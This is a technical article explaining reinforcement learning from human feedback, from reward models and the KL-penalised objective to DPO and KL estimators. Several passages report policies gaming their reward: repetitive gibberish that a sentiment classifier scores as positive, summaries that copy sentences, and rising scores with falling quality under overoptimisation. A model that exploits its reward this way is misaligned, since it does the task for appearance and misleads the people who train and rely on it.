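# Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models Against a Learned Reward Model

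## The parts: a language model, a reward model and a training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score, and the language model then trains to write answers that score highly. When an AI system makes the choices instead, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Most people first encountered RLHF through ChatGPT, whose 2022 announcement credited the method. RLHF began with video games and simulated robots, and by 2026 it is one of several stages in making a large model.

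### Tokens, completions and the policy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The user's text is the prompt, and the model's whole answer is the completion. The probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens drawn with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a completion with probability 0.18.

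For any prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible completions. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its action is the completion. This is an unusually simple kind of reinforcement learning because each episode consists of one prompt, one completion and one score, whereas a game-playing agent acts thousands of times in a world that changes as it acts.

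A freshly pretrained model makes a poor policy for answering questions, because pretraining has only taught it to continue text from the web. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that continues a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and Italy. The usual fix is supervised fine-tuning. People, or nowadays other models, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining, except that the prompt tokens do not count towards the loss. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert puts the current figure for a good general model at around a million. Reinforcement learning normally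 starts from the fine-tuned model.

### Where imitation falls short

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate human text, and the flaws of that objective are part of the reason to go further. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of the wrong synonym, because both are just tokens that differ from the human's text. The objective also raises the probability of every demonstration, including the bad ones.

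Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026). For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. Hardly anyone could demonstrate one by controlling the joints of a non-human body, but anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. A system that only imitates demonstrations also cannot go far beyond human performance, according to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

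Several popular methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both approaches produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of functions and the optimisation is exact. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any, yet using one tends to work better in practice. The explanation they favour is that for many tasks, a good reward model is simpler to learn than a good policy, much as a filled-in sudoku is easier to check than to solve. A limited set of comparisons may then be enough to learn the reward model, which reinforcement learning uses to train the policy. Their summarisation experiments found evidence against several rival explanations, but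 they call their own only the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

### How comparisons become a score

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the network's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token, while the new layer turns it into one number, usually a weighted sum of the representation at the final token of the completion. That representation is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Developers typically start from the supervised fine-tuned model, because scoring text requires understanding it, and only the new layer begins with random values. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger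 size could be unstable.

The reward model's training data are comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. A standard reward model learns only from that choice, not from a score or a stated reason. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

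To get from choices to scores, the standard recipe borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of completion y to prompt x, and let Δ be the score gap between two completions A and B to the same prompt:

Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

When two completions have equal scores, the predicted chance that people will prefer either one is 50%. The predicted chance that they will prefer the higher-scoring completion is 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

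A probability suits the data better than a yes-or-no answer because people disagree. The labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

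loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the scores of two completions differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose the higher-scoring completion and 1.31 when the person chose the other. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to this gap equals the probability the model gave to the choice the person did not make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore changes the scores most when the person makes a choice to which the model gave a low probability.

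Labellers often rank more than two completions at a time. For InstructGPT they ranked between four and nine, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt. These pairs are strongly correlated, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

The formula uses only the gap between the two completions' scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction and no loss. Because both completions in a comparison answer the same prompt, the added amount could differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. Scores of 4 for a poem and 2 for tax advice therefore do not show that the poem is better. A score of zero has no natural meaning either. Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that human-written reference summaries average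 zero, and Ouyang and colleagues do the same with their labellers' demonstrations, but these are conventions for keeping the numbers in a convenient range.

### The inner loop and the outer cycle

Once there is a reward model, it can be used to train the policy. Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. The policy writes two completions, and the reward model scores them at 1.8 and 0.4. A program then calculates how much more probable each completion is under the policy than under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and subtracts a penalty for this drift. The penalty might reduce the scores to 1.5 and 0.3. The learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make completions like the first more probable and completions like the second less probable. The updated policy then writes completions to new prompts, and the loop repeats.

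The training loop repeats many times. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million completions per run, and for their simplest tasks the reward model had learned from only 5,000 human choices. A reward model is useful because labellers could not practically judge every completion, and it lets a small number of their judgments guide a very large amount of training.

A reward model learns from completions that an earlier policy generated, and as training changes the policy, its completions look less and less like those. If training continues long enough against the same reward model, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Developers therefore use an outer cycle in which they collect new comparisons on completions from the improved policy, retrain the reward model with them, and optimise the policy again. One pass through this cycle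 is called a round. Ouyang and colleagues say the cycle can continue indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons came from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning alone.

During the inner loop, the classic set-up keeps four models in memory:

| Model | Usual starting point | Job in the inner loop | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Supervised fine-tuned model | Writes completions | Change at every update |
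| Reference policy | The same model | Supplies the probabilities for the drift penalty | Frozen |
| Reward model | Language model with a single-number output | Scores completions | Frozen until the next round |
| Value model | Copy of the reward model | Predicts the score to expect, as a baseline | Change at every update |

The value model is used to reduce noise. A score of 1.5 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the policy usually gets 0.5 or 2.5 on that prompt. Stiennon and colleagues made all of these models the same size, so training a policy of 6.7 billion parameters meant holding roughly 27 billion parameters in memory. Some newer algorithms omit the value model and instead compare several completions to the same prompt.

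### From video games to InstructGPT

Learning from human ratings has a longer history in robotics and control, but the present form goes back to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Their contractors compared pairs of clips from Atari games and simulated robots, each one or two seconds long, and typically chose between them in three to five seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the backflip took about an hour of human time. The inner loop and the outer cycle ran at the same time, so the reward model learned from new comparisons while the agent was still practising.

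Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models two years later, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model continued stories in a requested style well enough that people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. In summarisation, a policy trained with 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people, but the researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, so the training may have rewarded something other than what was wanted.

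Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising their labellers more closely, using larger models and collecting about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Some of that advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points.

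In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the varied requests that customers typed into OpenAI's interface. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked completions. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning in these comparisons, so the figures reflect the combined effect of the demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning alone gave better results than prompting GPT-3 with examples, and that adding reinforcement learning improved them further.

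### Learned rewards and checkable ones

Some tasks need no reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with it, and the result can serve as the reward in the same inner loop. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a very simple version, in which the reward is 1 if the extracted answer matches the correct one after the format is cleaned up, and 0 otherwise.

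There is a good argument for using such a check where one exists. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 had one for every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, and they skipped the reward model because its noise could have dominated the training signal (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). *GLM-5* (2026), which describes another large model, calls rule-based rewards precise. But they cover only what someone can write a rule for, and nobody has a program that checks whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone.

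In 2026, large general-purpose models commonly train on both verifiable rewards and learned reward models. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts with verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, continues with software engineering, and then applies RLHF as a separate stage to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) chooses the reward by task. Programs check logic, code and explicit instructions, while a learned reward model scores responses to open-ended requests by estimating the chance that each would beat a fixed reference answer.

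The distinction between the two is less clear when a language model checks the answers, because the reward then depends on a model's judgment even though the question has a right answer. For science and mathematics questions, Step 3.5 Flash replaced a rule-based checker with a language model that judges whether the answer is right. Results improved by 2% on average, presumably because a correct answer can take forms that a rule does not cover.

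## The objective: high scores without moving far from the starting model

The inner loop adjusts the policy's weights to increase a single number, which combines the reward model's scores with the penalty for drift. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to completion y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability that the reference policy gives it. The standard objective is:

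J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for an average over prompts from the training set and over the completions that the policy writes to them, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

This average is also over the policy's own completions, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A completion contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, if the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write it, and −0.69 nats if the policy is half as likely. The average is never negative, even though single contributions can be, and it is zero only when the two policies give every completion the same probability.

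The penalty coefficient β converts nats into reward. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats costs one unit of reward. Because both averages run over the same completions, a program can subtract the penalty from each score separately and train on the result, the penalised reward:

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory.

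### What each term does

When β is zero, the best policy is easy to find but not very useful, because it writes only the highest-scoring completions. Suppose a prompt has three possible completions, with scores of 0, 1 and 3. The average score reaches its maximum of 3 when the policy writes the third completion every time, and any probability on the other two lowers it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this concentration of probability distribution collapse. If several completions tie for the top score, the policy can divide its probability among them in any way, but all other completions still get none.

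Even a reward model that matched human preferences perfectly would not solve this, because the highest-scoring policy would still give only one completion per prompt. Korbak and colleagues argue that losing variety matters because the spread of a model's probabilities shows how uncertain it is, and because some useful methods, such as drawing many answers to a question and keeping the most common one, depend on variety. The loss may matter less to someone who wants an article summarised and needs only the best summary.

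Ziegler and colleagues tried training without the penalty in a test where the reward was known. They replaced human judgments with a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and had the policy continue excerpts from books. Without the penalty, the policy continued every excerpt they print with the same words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave text like this a 99.97% chance of being positive.

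They also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The completions varied a little more and were still gibberish. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain why:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + E[log π_ref(y | x)]

The penalty therefore encourages both variety and text that is likely under the reference policy. An entropy bonus encourages only variety, and far more varied texts are incoherent than readable.

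The opposite failure occurred in the same project when Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising their code. They write that this would usually lead to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. They had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. With the reward reversed, the policy soon wrote only such text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out when it had finished.

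The two failures show that the reward and the penalty do different jobs. Without the penalty, the policy wrote high-scoring nonsense. With a working penalty but a reversed reward, it wrote fluent text of the kind that labellers had rated worst. The penalty keeps completions readable, but it gives little protection against a reward that favours the wrong ones. In the style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

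### Solving for the best policy

The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Suppose the policy moves a tiny amount of probability from completion A to completion B. The objective then changes by that amount times the difference between their penalised rewards. (The move also changes the logarithms inside the penalty, but these effects cancel, because one completion gains exactly the probability that the other loses.)

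As long as B has the higher penalised reward, the move is an improvement. But it also makes B more probable relative to the reference policy, which increases B's penalty. The gains run out when every completion has the same penalised reward. Call that shared value c:

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = c

Rearranging for π(y) gives:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−c/β)

The last factor is the same for every completion, so its only role is to make the probabilities add up to 1. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible completions. The optimal policy π* is then:

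π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy's probability for each completion is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising something under a constraint, here that probabilities sum to 1.

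Adding 5 to every score for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which Z then removes, so the optimum does not change. It therefore does not matter here that comparisons leave the reward model's zero point undetermined. The scale of the scores matters only relative to β. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that dividing the objective by β leaves its solution unchanged, so doubling both the rewards and β gives the same policy. A value of β from one project therefore means little in another unless the two reward models use the same scale.

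Although the formula is exact, reinforcement learning is still needed because Z can't be computed in practice. Computing it would require scoring every possible completion, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^352 possible completions of 75 tokens. The formula also describes the policy that training should approach without giving the weights of a network that behaves that way.

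### A worked example

Suppose there are only three completions, A, B and C, so the sum is easy to compute. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the multipliers are e^0 = 1, e^1 = 2.72 and e^3 = 20.09. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.600, 0.815 and 2.009, which add up to Z = 3.424. Dividing each product by Z gives new probabilities of 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587. The table gives the results for other values of β.

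| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.522 | 0.319 | 0.159 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.935 | 2.86 | 1.95 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

The divergence at β = 1 is the average of the log ratios under the new policy. The log ratios are log(0.175/0.6) = −1.23 for A, −0.23 for B and 1.77 for C:

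KL = 0.175 × (−1.23) + 0.238 × (−0.23) + 0.587 × 1.77 ≈ 0.77 nats

The objective is therefore 2.00 − 0.77 = 1.23. Staying at the reference policy would give 0.60, and always writing C would give 3 − 2.30 = 0.70, so this policy scores higher than either. The penalised rewards are also equal, as expected from the derivation: 0 + 1.23 for A, 1 + 0.23 for B and 3 − 1.77 for C.

Completion A still has a probability of 17.5% at the optimum, even though it has the lowest score. That would be a problem if A were harmful, but forbidding it and dividing its probability between B and C in the best way would lower the objective from 1.23 to 1.04. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that any non-zero penalty forces a trade-off between the average return, including the penalty, and the probability of bad outputs.

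The values of β used in practice are often much smaller than those in the table. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the reference policy's completions, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. If two summaries' scores differ by 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by e^10, or about 22,000, when β = 0.1, and by about 300 trillion when β = 0.03. These factors apply to whole completions. Spread evenly over 75 tokens, they are only about 1.14 and 1.56 per token.

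### The same objective as one divergence

The objective has two terms, but the closed form makes it possible to write it with one. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Put this into the objective in place of r(y). The reference policy's probabilities cancel, leaving:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on the policy. Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*. This also confirms that π* is the only best policy, since a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Unlike the penalty in J, which measures distance from the starting model, this divergence measures distance from π*.

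KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters here. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over completions from the policy π, while the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over completions from the target π*. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL with the training data as the target.

The difference shows up when the policy cannot match the target exactly. Suppose the target gives 49.5% to formal answers, 49.5% to casual ones and 1% to answers that lurch between the two styles. Suppose also that a limited policy has only two options. It can write formal answers every time, or it can spread its probability equally over all three kinds:

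| Policy | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal answers only | 0.70 | Infinite |
| One third on each kind | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The reverse KL is lower for the policy that never produces casual answers. It is an average over the policy's own answers, so the missing casual answers add no term, while probability on the jumbled answers raises it a great deal. The forward KL is higher for the policy without casual answers, and in fact infinite, because the target produces casual answers half the time. Researchers describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering.

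The objective can narrow the range of answers a policy gives in two ways. First, the target concentrates on high-scoring answers as β shrinks (see the table of β values). Second, when a policy does not match the target, the reverse KL penalizes it less for omitting some good kinds of answer than for including bad ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a few kinds of answer to this second effect when the policy cannot represent the target. It also cites 2025 work in which forward-KL and other alternatives improved the success rate both on a first attempt and over several attempts.

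It is less clear how much the second effect matters for large language models. Lambert cautions that the usual intuition assumes a policy with a single peak, whereas a language model can represent many kinds of answer at once. If a policy is flexible enough to match π*, the objective would not favor dropping anything that π* includes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* goes further and proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every completion that the reference policy does. This result is true but weak. Completion A still has a probability of 1.4% at β = 0.5, but with a larger gap in reward it would almost never be sampled.

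The reverse KL is still more practical because training can estimate it from the policy's own completions, which the inner loop already produces. Estimating the forward KL would require completions from π*, and developers would have little need for training if they could easily sample those. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore proposes only an approximation of the forward KL, which compares the two distributions within a small group of completions to the same prompt.

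### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the closed form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, which describes how plausible each possibility is before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is exp(r/β), which describes how well each possibility fits the evidence. Their rescaled product is the posterior, π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by searching for the closest distribution that a model can represent.

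The reading is clearest when rewards are never positive, because exp(r) can then be a probability. If r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on its text being inoffensive. In the worked example, subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged and gives scores of −3, −2 and 0, with likelihoods of 0.05, 0.14 and 1. One could sample from the optimum without training by drawing completions from the reference policy and accepting each with probability equal to its likelihood. About 17% of the draws would be accepted, and 59% of those would be C.

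On this view, β sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest under a strong penalty, while under a very weak penalty the evidence is treated as nearly certain. This view also distinguishes a reward that defines the wrong target from training that fails to reach the right one, and the two failures have different remedies.

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to collapse, while a method that minimises a forward KL divergence, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of the standard objective. They infer that the divergence accounts for the success. That inference looks weaker in 2026, because a number of recipes now drop the penalty,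 many of them for tasks with verifiable rewards.

The Bayesian reading has other gaps. In ordinary inference the data determine how strong the evidence is, but here a developer picks β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such choices. The account also doesn't explain why the average reward during training rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, as researchers at Anthropic found in 2022.

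### What the optimum cannot reach, and what training does not

Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, a completion with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This rarely happens, since a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. In practice, sampling is a much tighter limit. Suppose the reference policy generates a certain kind of answer once in a trillion completions. Under the formula, it would need a reward about 28β higher to become as probable as an answer the reference policy generates almost every time, which is quite possible when β is small. But the policy learns only from completions it actually generates, and a run of two million completions would almost certainly never include this kind of answer unless training first made it far more common.

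Training can stop short of the optimal policy even when that policy is close enough to the reference policy to estimate by sampling. Ziegler and colleagues measured this in the task with the review classifier, using a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the trained policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger divergences because estimating the optimum would have taken too many samples.

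More training on the same prompts does not remove every source of error. Li and colleagues divide the shortfall on new prompts into three parts. The optimiser may not find the best policy for the training prompts, those prompts may by chance be unrepresentative, and the policy may do better on them than on new ones. Under simplifying assumptions, including a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, they prove that the shortfall of a fully optimised policy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts. They assume the true reward is known, so errors in a learned reward model add to this shortfall.

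### InstructGPT's pretraining term

The KL penalty compares the two policies only on completions to the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that this did not preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. After reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models.

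Their remedy was to add a third term to the objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E_pretrain[log π(z)]

Here z is a piece of text from the pretraining data, and γ sets the weight of the new term. The term grows when the policy gives z a higher probability, so each update combines reinforcement learning with a little further pretraining. Lambert describes this as adding a forward KL towards the pretraining data to an objective that is otherwise a reverse KL. Ouyang and colleagues use "InstructGPT" for the models trained with this term, unless they say otherwise.

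The extra term reduced the drops in performance on all of these tests without much change in labellers' preferences, and the model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD.

Simply raising β worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably, and performance on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered at any value tested. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference policy, instead of the supervised fine-tuned model, gave similar results. Raising β was probably less effective because it only holds the policy closer to its reference on the kinds of prompt that customers send, while the pretraining term trains the policy directly on a much wider range of text.

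### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows from the same closed form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the rearranged formula that expresses a reward in terms of its optimal policy, r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gap Δ between the scores of two completions, A and B, to the same prompt. Both scores contain the intractable term β · log Z(x), so it cancels. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives Δ = β · log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β · log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)). This gap goes into the same loss used to train a reward model, but training now updates the policy's weights. Each update raises the probability of the chosen completion relative to the rejected one, and the change is largest when the policy's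 implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Because the policy does not need to generate completions during training, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, place DPO outside the family of methods that maximise expected reward over the policy's own samples.

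## Measuring and applying the distance penalty

The KL divergence, like Z in the formula for the optimal policy, is a sum over every possible completion, so a training program cannot compute it exactly. The program could sum over the whole vocabulary at one position, but the probabilities at the next position depend on which token came before.

Programs therefore estimate the divergence from samples. The policy writes a completion, and then both the policy and the reference policy compute the probability of each token in it. Since a completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its log ratio is a sum:

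log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. If a completion has three tokens with log ratios of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1, it contributes 0.6 nats. The average over many completions estimates the divergence. Lambert notes that practitioners watch this number during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

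The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes reducing the noise by Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a sampled value with an exact average where a program can compute one. Most training code uses one of three simpler formulas.

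### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three ways to turn a sample into an estimate. For a token that the policy has sampled, let u be the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's:

u = π_ref / π

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ · (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, then u is 0.5, and the estimates are 0.69 for k1, 0.24 for k2 and 0.19 for k3. An estimator only has to be right on average, however, so these values need not agree. Suppose that the vocabulary has just two tokens, A and B. If A rises from 0.2 to 0.4, B must fall from 0.8 to 0.6:

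| Estimator | When the policy samples A | When it samples B | Average (40% A, 60% B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.288 | 0.105 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.041 | 0.121 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.046 | 0.105 |

The true divergence is 0.105 nats. k1 and k3 are unbiased, so their averages each equal the true value, while the average of k2 is 16% too high.

The table also shows that k1 is noisy because it swings between positive and negative values. The k3 formula adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples because u averages 1. Weighting π_ref/π by π and summing gives the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1. The term also tends to offset k1's swings, with a value of −0.5 for A and +0.33 for B. The k3 estimate is never negative because log u is never greater than u − 1.

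Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, k1 had a standard deviation of 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k2 and k3, but k2's bias had grown from 0.2% to 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

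*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does not hold in general. If training has cut a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.002 and the policy still samples it, k1 is −4.6 but k3 is 94. For some pairs of distributions, the variance of k3 is infinite.

### In the reward or in the loss

The program can apply the estimate in two places. The first is the reward, where the program subtracts β times the estimate from the reward model's score to get the penalised reward. Here it treats the estimate as a fixed number, like the score. Ziegler and colleagues applied k1 this way, as did InstructGPT, both using an algorithm called PPO.

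Alternatively, the program can add β times the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Software then differentiates the estimate directly to work out how each weight affects it. GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, made this placement popular, and it uses k3. One argument for k3 was that it is an unbiased, low-noise estimate of the divergence. However, training uses the gradient of the estimate rather than its value, and the gradient of an unbiased estimate can be biased.

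### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

A change in the policy's weights affects the average of an estimate k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each completion, and it changes how often the policy writes each completion. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)]

Differentiating the estimate inside the loss gives only the first term, because the completions are fixed by then. Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the second term, because reinforcement learning works by making completions more or less frequent according to their reward.

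For k1, the first term is zero. The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) is just ∇log π(y). Its average over the policy's own completions is:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y) / π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is therefore zero whatever the reference policy is, and the penalty adds only noise. If k1 is in the reward instead, the second term is the whole gradient, so the penalty works as intended.

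The two-token example gives the same result in numbers. Let z be the network's raw output, or logit, for A minus its logit for B, so that A's probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The policy samples A 40% of the time and B 60%. Raising z by a small amount changes log π by 0.6 times that amount for A and −0.4 times for B, so the average change is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

The true divergence has a gradient of 0.235 with respect to z, so a correct penalty pushes A's probability back down towards 0.2. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that k2 in the loss gives exactly this gradient, even though its value is biased. The gradient of ½(log u)² is the log ratio times ∇log π, the same expression as for k1 in the reward.

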